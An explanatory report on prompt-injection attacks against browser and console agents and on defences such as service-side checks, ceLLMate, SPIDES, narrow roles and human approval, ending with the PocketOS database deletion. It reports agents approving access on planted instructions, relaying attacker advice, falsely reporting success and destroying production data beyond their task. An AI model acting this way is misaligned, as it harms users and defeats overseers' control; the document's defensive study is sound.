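The webhook scenario may not show a fault in the agent, because the user asked it to do whatever the guide listed. A new employee with the same instructions might well have registered the address. The consent scenario is better evidence of a fault, since nobody had asked the agent to change anything.

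The agents used Browser Use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, or GPT-5.5. They worked from DOM text without screenshots and could take at most 12 steps. Hossen ran all the pages on a local server, which treated every request as coming from the signed-in user. The server recorded approvals and registrations but gave nobody real access. Some real services require a password or second factor before an approval. The server never did, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would get past that check.

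### Results with and without planted text

| Condition | Runs | Action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Planted text, policy in the prompt (consent scenario, Haiku only) | 10 | 7 |
| Planted text, check at the service | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless text instead | 92 | 0 |
| Task names the action, check at the service | 73 | 73 |

The 73 undefended attacks comprised 53 approvals and 20 registrations. GPT-5.5 accounted for 18 of them and Haiku for the other 55.

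The runs with harmless text show that the agents didn't approve things at random. The control is stronger for webhooks, where the harmless guide still linked to the settings page and the agents registered nothing in any of the 20 runs. In the consent scenario, Hossen removed the link to the approval page along with the planted text, so those runs can't show whether the link alone would have led an agent to approve.

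The 73 runs also repeat a smaller set of attacks, with one planted text per scenario, so the repeats show how consistently the agents reacted to each text. Even for a single text, ten successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the success rate.

Other wordings worked less often. In a separate experiment, Hossen tested an earlier version of the consent pages. GPT-5.4 approved the access in four of ten runs and Haiku in all ten. When the text was less direct and in small print, Haiku approved the access in four runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The 100% figure therefore applies to a direct request in the main body of a page.

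Warnings on the approval page made no difference. In all 53 approvals, the page displayed a permission code that contained the word "privileged". One version of the page also asked the reader to review the details before approving, and Haiku still approved access in all ten runs with that version.

### A written policy in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model which instructions to follow. Hossen added a paragraph to Haiku's prompt stating that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that text on web pages was untrusted. Hossen also told the model to refuse unrelated requests and finish the summary anyway.

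Seven of ten attacks still succeeded with the policy in place. In the other three runs, the agent never sent the request. With so few runs, it isn't clear that the policy helped. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between seven and ten successes about 21% of the time. The policy may also have interfered with legitimate requests, because the agent didn't complete the approval in one of the ten runs in which the user had asked for it.

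The same paragraph had seemed much more effective on the earlier version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. Those pages used addresses that named each party's role, marked the planted text as untrusted in their code, and described the approval in the same technical terms as the policy. Hossen suggests that the model was reacting to these cues. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which cue mattered. But a real attacker wouldn't label a note as untrusted, so a company that tests its prompt on clearly labelled examples could easily overestimate the protection.

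Hossen did not test the written policy with GPT-5.5, which might have followed it more reliably.

### A check at the service

Hossen's other defence leaves the agent alone and changes the service, which compares each request with the user's task:

1. Before the agent opens any page, a program extracts the application and account, or the webhook address, that the user named. If the user named none, the envelope is empty.
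2. The service receives the envelope through a channel that web pages can't alter.
3. When an approval arrives, the service compares the application and account in its own records with the envelope. It also checks that the submitted scope is the one it displayed. For a webhook, the address must match exactly.
4. If anything differs, the service refuses the request and shows an error page.

The agents followed the planted text as readily as before. In 70 runs they sent 103 requests, including retries after a refusal, and the service rejected them all.

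That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack tasks named nothing to approve. The envelope was therefore empty, and the service would have refused any request. The same check also let all 73 authorised runs finish, which is more informative because a check that blocked everything would have stopped them.

Hossen also tested a case in which the user authorised an application's access to one account but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Haiku submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing. The protection depends on how detailed the envelope is, because Haiku's requests would have been accepted if it had named only the application.

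The main difficulty is getting that detail from an ordinary request. Hossen's program recognises only two sentence patterns and treats every other task as authorising nothing. It also doesn't compare the scope with the task, so an application the user named could ask for more permissions than the user expected.

The method would be even harder to use for console work. In the load-balancer job, the engineer discovered partway through that a port was closed. The ticket asked for a working service and presumably didn't name the port, so a check like Hossen's would have blocked the fix, and the agent would have had to stop and ask the engineer to approve it. Asking might be acceptable before opening a port to the internet, but it would be tedious for every routine setting.

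The service also has to recognise that an agent is controlling the session, which the cloud provider's records may not show. The check covers only certain requests, so an attacker who knew this could steer the agent to another action with the same effect.

### Advice that reaches the user

In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent still repeated the planted advice in its final report, telling the user to approve the access as a next step, usually in the attacker's own words. The agent never pointed out in these reports that the access had nothing to do with the task.

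If a user followed the report, the approval would be a real click by the account holder, and a check designed for agents might not apply to it. The advice is also more persuasive coming from the user's own assistant than from a stranger's email. Hossen didn't test whether people would follow the advice.

The wording of the error page may affect how accurately agents report a refusal. For webhooks, agents read that the service could not add the address, and they reported the failed registration in every final report. For approvals, they read only that the review could not be completed, which may explain the two false reports of success mentioned earlier. Hossen recommends that the service tell the user about a refusal directly.

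### Anthropic's tests of newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of training and chose ones in which the agent always sees the planted text, so an agent couldn't pass by failing to reach it. A program in each scenario checked whether the attack had worked.

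The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, both without safeguards and with "auto mode", which has two layers. One flags text the agent reads that looks like a planted instruction, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. The table shows results for models that reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
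|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The zero for Opus 5 thus reflects both the model and its safeguards. The result for Mythos 5 is due almost entirely to the safeguards. The middle columns are the relevant ones for a company that runs one of these models in its own browser software without auto mode.

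The browser test results don't include how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked. This matters for console work because a safeguard that stopped every firewall change would be safe but of little help. Hossen's authorised runs measured how many legitimate actions the service-side check blocked, and a similar control would make Anthropic's result of zero more useful.

Anthropic also tested agents that operate a whole desktop, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one scenario, both with and without the first layer of safeguards. In February, Opus 4.6 did far worse in a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports a breach rate after 200 attempts of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. If the scenarios were similar, the models improved rapidly in less than six months.

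### Gray Swan and OpenAI results

The security company Gray Swan worked with British and US government institutes and several AI companies to build a benchmark that allows comparison between developers. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The results come from Anthropic's card, except the one for Fable 5, which comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

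| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the public versions of its competitors' models, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they are unlikely to explain Claude's lead.

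The Claude models' robustness ranking changes between tests. Sonnet 5 was the most robust in the browser but the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Mythos 5 was close to the best on that benchmark but failed more than half of the browser scenarios. A low score on a general prompt-injection test is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent resists instructions planted in web pages.

OpenAI published new safety results for GPT-6 Sol in October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the instruction is in outside material, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different attacks.

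Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and their predecessors' scores are a poor guide to how well they would resist planted instructions in a browser. Attackers' success rates against Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed by a factor of eight, even though both models came from the same company. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. Fable 5 would therefore probably have scored close to Mythos 5's 29.7% in the browser test without auto mode.

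### Why the results differ so much

Better models explain part of the gap between attacks succeeding in all 73 runs and in none of 129 scenarios, but probably not all of it. The same model, GPT-5.5, followed the planted text in all 18 of Hossen's undefended runs, whereas attackers in the Gray Swan benchmark had a 20.8% chance of success against it even with 15 attempts.

One likely reason is the type of action the attackers requested. Gray Swan's attackers were trying to steal private data, destroy files, take over systems or move money. Models have some chance of recognising these actions as harmful, however the planted text describes them. Approving an application or registering an address looks like ordinary administration, and it's harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. The same is true of many dangerous console actions, such as opening a port or creating a key.

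Hossen's attacks were also short, requiring the agent to follow a link and press a button, or fill in one field. Hossen points out that in WASP, an earlier benchmark of attacks on web agents, agents began to follow planted instructions far more often than they completed the attacker's goal. If the agent fails partway through an attack, the attack counts as unsuccessful, so an agent can look secure because it is bad at completing tasks. This protection will disappear as agents get better at long tasks.

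The definitions of success differ too. Hossen counts any completed approval or registration whose details the task didn't authorise, including the disputed webhook runs. Anthropic's card doesn't list the goals of the browser attacks, so it isn't clear whether any involved an unrequested approval.

Testing Opus 5 on Hossen's pages, with and without auto mode, would answer much of this. Opus 5 would probably resist the planted instructions more often than Haiku did. It is harder to predict whether auto mode would block the approval, because its second layer would have to flag a routine-looking click as dangerous.

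Both sources also had an interest in the results, because Anthropic was testing its own product and Hossen was testing a defence he had designed.

### What zero out of 129 can exclude

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose the 129 scenarios were independent draws from all the attacks an agent might meet, and each had the same chance *p* of success. The chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁹. The largest *p* that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one for which this equals 5%:

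(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%.

A true rate of 1% would be quite compatible with the result. It would produce a clean sheet about 27% of the time.

Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the formula shouldn't use all 1,290 attempts (ten per scenario), which would give a limit of 0.23%. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 scenarios. If those successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 40 scenarios.

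Even the 2.3% limit assumes that real attacks resemble a random sample of the test scenarios, which isn't really true. Anthropic selected the scenarios, while attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it. Opus 5 with auto mode also had a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. But *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) then reported a targeted attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small sample.

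That attack was on a coding tool, so it doesn't give a success rate for browser agents, but it does show that a single new method can get past defences that had a perfect record until then. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks worked on frontier models from every provider. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

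The zero is still good news, because Opus 4.8 without safeguards failed in 81 of the same scenarios. An attacker now has to find something better than the methods in that set. But the result doesn't show that an engineer can safely leave an administrator's session open to any web page.

### Where outsiders' text enters a console

Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, adverts and scripts among the places where attackers can plant instructions. The cloud provider controls most of what a console displays, so text from outsiders would mainly appear in the data it shows. An agent may also read tickets and guides in other tabs during the same task.

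| Where the text is | Who could put it there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guide or working document | Anyone who can edit or publish it | Demonstrated by Hossen on test pages |
| Comment on a public page | Any visitor who can post | Demonstrated on a commercial AI browser |
| Field in a business record | Someone who supplies data for the record | Demonstrated on a sales agent that used tools |
| Support ticket | A customer or outside contributor | Part of Hossen's threat model |
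| Log line | Anyone who can send a request to the server | Inferred |
| Resource name or tag | Someone with limited access, or a customer whose input becomes part of a name | Inferred |
| Marketplace listing | A seller or reviewer | Inferred |

Hossen describes a case involving Perplexity's commercial browser, Comet, that the browser company Brave made public in August 2025. When a user asked Comet's agent to summarise a page, a comment on the page led the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's signed-in mailbox and post it in a reply.

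The record-field case comes from a test by the security company Reco. An agent using Claude Fable 5 read a sales record that contained a false internal note, then looked up another company unrelated to the task, although its instructions explicitly told it to treat such fields as data. The agent made the query through a tool, without clicking anything, but a cloud console also consists largely of fields that other people and programs have filled in.

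**Log lines** are probably the most worrying of the inferred routes. A public web server often records part of each request it receives, so a stranger may be able to put text in the log without an account. An agent diagnosing an unhealthy server has good reason to open that log, and it may have permission to change the server's settings. But the attacker's text may be cut short or encoded, and it could be one line among millions. An agent working from screenshots would see only the lines on the screen, while one that reads the DOM might see more.

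Resource names and tags are harder for attackers to plant instructions in, because changing them normally requires access to the account. A contractor with permission to label servers could try to influence an administrator's agent this way. Customers could try it through file names if an application stores their uploads under the original names and the agent browses that storage.

Marketplaces are designed to show listings written by outsiders, but an agent would see these only when choosing software to install. Providers may also review listings before publishing them.

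Hossen assumes that the attacker can't alter the user's task. That assumption fails if a company lets an agent take jobs straight from a ticket queue, because an attacker who can file a ticket can write the task. The service-side check would then build its envelope from the attacker's words and approve what the ticket requested. To use such a check, the company would need an employee to confirm the ticket's details first.

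## Limits on what the agent's session can do

A company can limit an agent's session with the provider's permissions, software in the browser, or human approval of changes. A role with narrow permissions is the most dependable limit, because the provider enforces it whatever the agent has read or decided. Two browser defences stopped every attack in their tests, though both tests relied on favourable assumptions. Human approval is weaker than it sounds, as people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 testers.

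### Roles apply to clicks as well as commands

AWS and Azure apply the same permission check to console clicks as to commands, so an agent whose role can't delete servers can't delete them from the console either. The same should hold on Google Cloud.

The simplest restriction is a read-only role. *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* gives a policy for EC2, AWS's virtual-server service, that allows every request whose name begins with "Describe", such as the request that lists servers. AWS refuses all other requests unless another rule permits them. An agent with this role can answer questions about the servers but can't fix them, and it can still leak what it reads.

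A role for one task is harder to get right because a single console page may need several kinds of API request. AWS's *Example policies to control access to the Amazon EC2 console* warns that someone with permission only for DescribeVolumes, the request that lists disks, will get errors when trying to view disks in the console. The company therefore has to test the role by clicking through the pages, and may be tempted to clear the errors by granting far too many permissions.

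An agent that sets up access may choose a role with more permissions than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the company's automatic check blocked it. A person should write the agent's role, and the role should not let the agent change its own permissions.

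### A role for restarting one server

Suppose an agent has to watch the monitoring pages and restart a server named orders-1 when it stops responding. In words, the role would be:

1. The agent may view servers and their settings in one region.
2. The agent may read metrics and alarms in that region.
3. The agent may restart the server with the identifier of orders-1, and no other.
4. AWS refuses everything else, including deleting servers, opening ports, creating keys, using CloudShell and switching to another role.

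AWS publishes a similar policy that lets someone start, stop and reboot any server tagged with the owner "Bob". The agent here only needs permission to reboot. Without permission to stop the server, it can't switch it off and then run out of turns before turning it back on. Specifying the server by its identifier is also safer than using a tag, because anyone who can edit tags could extend the agent's permission to another server. But the identifier changes if the company replaces the machine, and someone then has to update the role.

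With this role, a misplaced click on another server's restart button does nothing. The role still leaves several things exposed:

- **Details of other servers.** A role can't limit EC2's Describe requests to particular servers, as AWS explained in an older post, so the console shows them all. The agent can read their addresses, networks and firewall rules. A broad "Describe" permission can also reveal start-up scripts, in which engineers sometimes leave passwords.
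- **Badly timed restarts.** The role controls which server the agent restarts, but not how often or for what reason. An agent that misreads a graph could restart a healthy server during the busiest hour, or restart it repeatedly.
- **Planted instructions.** Text in an alarm or a resource name could persuade the agent to restart orders-1, and AWS would accept the request.
- **Other websites.** The role has no effect on the engineer's email or chat. If the agent works in the engineer's usual browser, it could copy server details into either.

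A separate browser profile would deal with most of the last problem. The others remain because the agent needs those permissions for its job.

### Short sessions, separate accounts and protected resources

A short session limits how long an agent can keep making mistakes and how long an attacker can use a stolen cookie. It does little to prevent a single serious mistake, since deleting a database takes one request. It also interrupts long jobs, and agents have handled unexpected login prompts badly in tests.

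A separate account is a stronger barrier, because an agent in a test account can't damage production unless its role or sign-on portal gives it access there. Alibaba Cloud used disposable accounts for this kind of isolation when it checked help pages. The method doesn't help when a job has to change the production account itself.

In production, a company can block destructive actions above the level of individual roles. On AWS, a rule called a service control policy can stop even an administrator from deleting databases. It restricts permissions regardless of the tool used, so it also applies in the console. According to AWS, these policies affect only an organisation's member accounts, not the account that manages the organisation. Some ordinary jobs, such as switching to spot pricing on Azure, include a deletion, so an agent under a similar block would have to hand that step to a person.

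A rule that targets AI agents may miss one that works in a browser. An example rule from AWS lets agents that connect through its MCP server read stored files but not delete them. Requests made by clicking in the console lack the mark that this rule checks for, so it wouldn't stop the same agent from deleting the files that way. A rule that names the agent's own role would cover both routes.

Deletion protection applies to a single resource. AWS offers it for databases, Google Cloud has a similar setting for virtual servers, and Azure lets administrators lock a resource against deletion. The protection works only if the agent's role can't turn it off, and it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the data or closing a port that the service needs. Backups help with overwritten data, but restoring one loses any changes made since the backup. The company should keep backups where the agent has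 no permission to delete them.

The argument for these limits is based on how the providers' permission checks work. No published trial appears to have measured how much harm the limits prevent when agents work in a console.

### Checking the requests that leave the browser

A role can't apply different limits to different tasks, and it can't restrict the agent's use of other companies' websites. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that does both by inspecting the requests the browser sends.

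The researchers chose to restrict requests because clicks are hard to regulate. A rule against clicking at a certain position would have a different effect on every page. When they stopped an agent from opening a particular site directly, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. A request is easier to interpret. On GitLab, for instance, a request to one particular address always means "add an SSH key", a credential that gives its holder access to the user's projects.

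The website's owner publishes a list of what each request does. Before the agent opens any page, an AI model reads the user's task and selects the smallest set of permissions the task needs. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then blocks every other request, including requests to unrelated sites. Three models from 2025 chose the right permissions in at least 94% of shopping, travel and software tasks. Some of their mistakes gave the agent too much access, and others left out a permission it needed.

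To test the extension, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and register an attacker's key, although the permitted task was only to comment on or upvote an issue. The extension blocked all 12 and increased response time by 7.25% to 15%.

Every attack needed an action that the task didn't allow, so the result confirms that the blocking works but doesn't cover misuse of a permitted action. If the task allowed the agent to restart orders-1, a planted instruction to restart it would not be blocked. But the extension can count requests, so it could permit one restart and refuse a second, which the AWS role in the example can't do.

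To use this on a cloud console, someone would have to list what each console request does and keep the list current. CloudShell would be especially difficult because one connection can carry any command. Blocking the shell completely would be safest.

### Tracking where information came from

An agent sends the same request whether it restarts a server because an alarm went off or because a stranger's note told it to. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, try to distinguish these cases by tracking what the agent has read. Their system gives each piece of a page two labels, one recording whether the site's operator vouches for the text and the other listing who may read it. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, whose operators supply the labels. The system treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

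The rules are as follows:

1. The software hides untrusted or private text behind a placeholder, such as [var_2], before the main model sees the page.
2. The main model can ask a second model, which can't act, to process the hidden text. The answer stays hidden.
3. The main model can also ask to see the text. From then on, its whole working memory carries that text's restrictions, which never loosen.
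4. On a trusted site, the agent may click, submit a form or open a page only if no untrusted text could have influenced the action.
5. Filling in a field without submitting it, or acting on an untrusted site, is allowed if the condition in rule 4 holds or if the site may read the data involved.
6. If an action breaks these rules, the user has to approve it. The software always blocks tools that run code in the page.

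The second condition in rule 5 has a simple form. Let R_ctx be the set of readers permitted to see everything revealed to the agent so far, and R_arg the readers permitted to see any hidden text in the action. The agent may send the data to site *o* if

o ∈ R_ctx ∩ R_arg.

Zverev and colleagues tested the system on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed a very strong attacker, so the test software replaced the main model's next actions with the attacker's if a planted instruction reached that model. An attack could still fail if the run ended before the model reached the planted text. The table shows averages over five rounds, calculated from the paper's separate results for different kinds of task and attack.

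| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 95% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest drop with SPIDES, completing about six fewer of the 56 tasks. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES, partly because Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some runs that displayed passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that text from the main model. The models' running cost roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

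SOPGuard, which asks for approval when an agent moves data between sites, let through 53% to 73% of the same attacks. Many of them stayed within one site or didn't involve moving data. A stricter version of UCM, another defence, also stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES.

The zero follows from the rules, as long as the labels are right and the user makes no mistakes. In the test, a simulated user approved every legitimate request and refused every one the attacker had influenced. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so a real user's carelessness could matter a good deal.

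A cloud console's provider would have to label log lines, resource names and similar text as untrusted. The log would then be hidden from an agent investigating an unhealthy server. Once the agent asked to see a line, every later click would need approval, including the click to fix the firewall. This is reasonable protection against text that an outsider may have written to the log, but it could require approval at nearly every step of a repair.

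SPIDES doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, it may delete the wrong server without asking. It may also send private data to the wrong site, because rule 5 assumes that a decision free of untrusted text reflects the user's wishes.

### Two agents and one server

Several agents can also interfere with each other even when each follows its instructions correctly. Li and colleagues give the example of agent A, which has to permanently delete a virtual server, and agent B, which has to delete the same server and create a replacement.

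If B deletes the server first, A's request fails. A keeps retrying, and when B creates the replacement, A deletes that instead. If A deletes the server first, B's deletion fails, but B detects that the server is gone and creates the replacement, which A's instructions were meant to prevent. Neither error message shows that another agent has conflicting instructions.

Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver to coordinate such changes. It keeps a shared record of all resources but shows each session only its own resources and those explicitly shared with it. Before passing a request to the provider, it locks the resources the change affects. While one session is creating a server, for example, another can't delete the network segment the server will join. CloudWeaver also reserves limited capacity, such as network addresses, so that two sessions can't both claim the last address.

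When two requests conflict, CloudWeaver shows the blocked agent which resources are involved and what the other session is meant to do. This would stop that agent from retrying blindly, but someone would still have to decide whether the company wanted the server.

In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues ran six Azure operations from three sessions:

- Running them one at a time took 33.03 seconds.
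- Running them in parallel took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one because two operations were changing the same network.
- With CloudWeaver, all six succeeded in 25.55 seconds, 22.6% less time than running them one at a time.

This shows that the locks can prevent one real type of conflict without making every operation wait. The evidence is early, because the test used a small fixed sequence and didn't include the two agents' conflict over a server. The design is meant to work beneath every interface, but the paper reports no test with console clicks. If the console's requests did pass through it, the limited view could also hide the other servers that the role for orders-1 leaves visible.

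### What the approver sees

An approval request usually describes only the next step, which may look harmless out of context. For example, "attach the firewall group *web* to the database" sounds routine unless the reviewer knows that the agent opened that group to the whole internet four steps earlier.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the display matters. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

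| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers more information clearly helped. Whether stating the combined effect also helped is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were unsafe, and real reviewers see dangerous requests far less often, which probably makes them less watchful.

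Watching the agent work only partly substitutes for limiting its session. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised browser agents were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, which appeared side by side, and often missed actions as a result.

### How carefully people check repeated requests

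Anthropic most directly measured how often people stop dangerous commands from a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

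The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a production account. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check. But the result fits Anthropic's usage data, in which people approved 97% of permission prompts.

The human check would have added little to the automatic one, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, about 5%. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, a category that would include much console work.

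Reviews of AI-written code show a similar drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code in *Habituation at the Gate*. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over the same months, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

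Asking people for permission less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", which cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were then asked about. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. For a console, this favours removing a permission over asking the user each time.

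Too many approval prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed all actions without prompts.

A few well-placed approvals may work better than frequent permission prompts. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, although many of those rejections were probably about preferences, not safety. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study with 48 participants, found that confirmations during a task cut completion time by 13.54% and that 81% of participants preferred them. On a console, a company could let the agent work freely within a narrow role and require approval only for the few changes that are hard to undo. The approval screen would show the affected resource and the relevant earlier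 steps.

### Which limits help against which harm

The entries for ceLLMate, SPIDES and human approval draw on the tests above. The others are inferences from how each limit works.

| Limit | Agent's own errors | Planted instructions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Prevents changes | Prevents changes | The agent can leak what it reads |
| Task-specific role | Confines errors to permitted actions | Confines attacks to permitted actions | Misuse of those actions |
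| Short session | Helps a little | Helps a little | Damage that takes seconds |
| Separate account | Protects production | Protects production | Jobs in production itself |
| Block on destructive actions | Prevents the listed actions | Prevents the listed actions | Harmful changes not on the list |
| Deletion protection and backups | Reduces lasting loss | Reduces lasting loss | Outages and leaked data |
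| ceLLMate | Stops actions outside the task | Stops actions outside the task | Misuse of permitted actions |
| SPIDES | Little effect | Strong, if labels and approvals are right | The agent's own bad decisions |
| CloudWeaver | Reduces conflicts between sessions | Little effect, beyond hiding other sessions' resources | A harmful change that conflicts with nothing |
| Human approval | Catches some | Catches some | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |

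## Reported incidents with agents that held production access

In several public cases from 2026, AI agents deleted live databases without being asked to. The best-documented cases all involved API requests or typed commands. There appears to be no confirmed case of an agent doing similar damage by clicking in a cloud console. The deletions show what an agent with too much access can do, but they aren't evidence about clicking errors. Incident reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they leave out the runs where nothing went wrong.

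### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway, its cloud provider. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database's files. To do this, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

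The agent then used a command-line program to send a volumeDelete request to Railway's API, deleting a volume that held production data. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

In a reply to Crane, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That fits the facts, but a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covered only commands for git, a system that tracks changes to code, so it didn't literally apply to a database volume. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model can't be the only layer of safety, and the gap in this rule supports that conclusion.

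### Which credential the agent used

Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, which is almost certainly wrong. Crane's account and Railway's own, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, both describe a Railway token and reproduce the command, which went to Railway's server. Smith's article draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells tools for managing such credentials. It also describes the agent searching for the backups and deleting them separately, although a single request affected both the database and the backups.

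Crane and Railway disagree about how far PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway's list partly supports both positions. Narrower tokens existed, but apart from a sign-in method for third-party applications, none was limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. Even a token limited to the production project might therefore have allowed the deletion.

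### What PocketOS lost and got back

Railway customers could already restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it in the dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. At least one other customer discovered this before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

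If the agent had deleted the volume in the dashboard, PocketOS could have undone the deletion. Comparisons of success rates and costs don't include this advantage of the console. Clicks and commands may have the same permissions but differ in other safeguards, so a company should check both routes before choosing one for an agent.

When Crane wrote about the deletion more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

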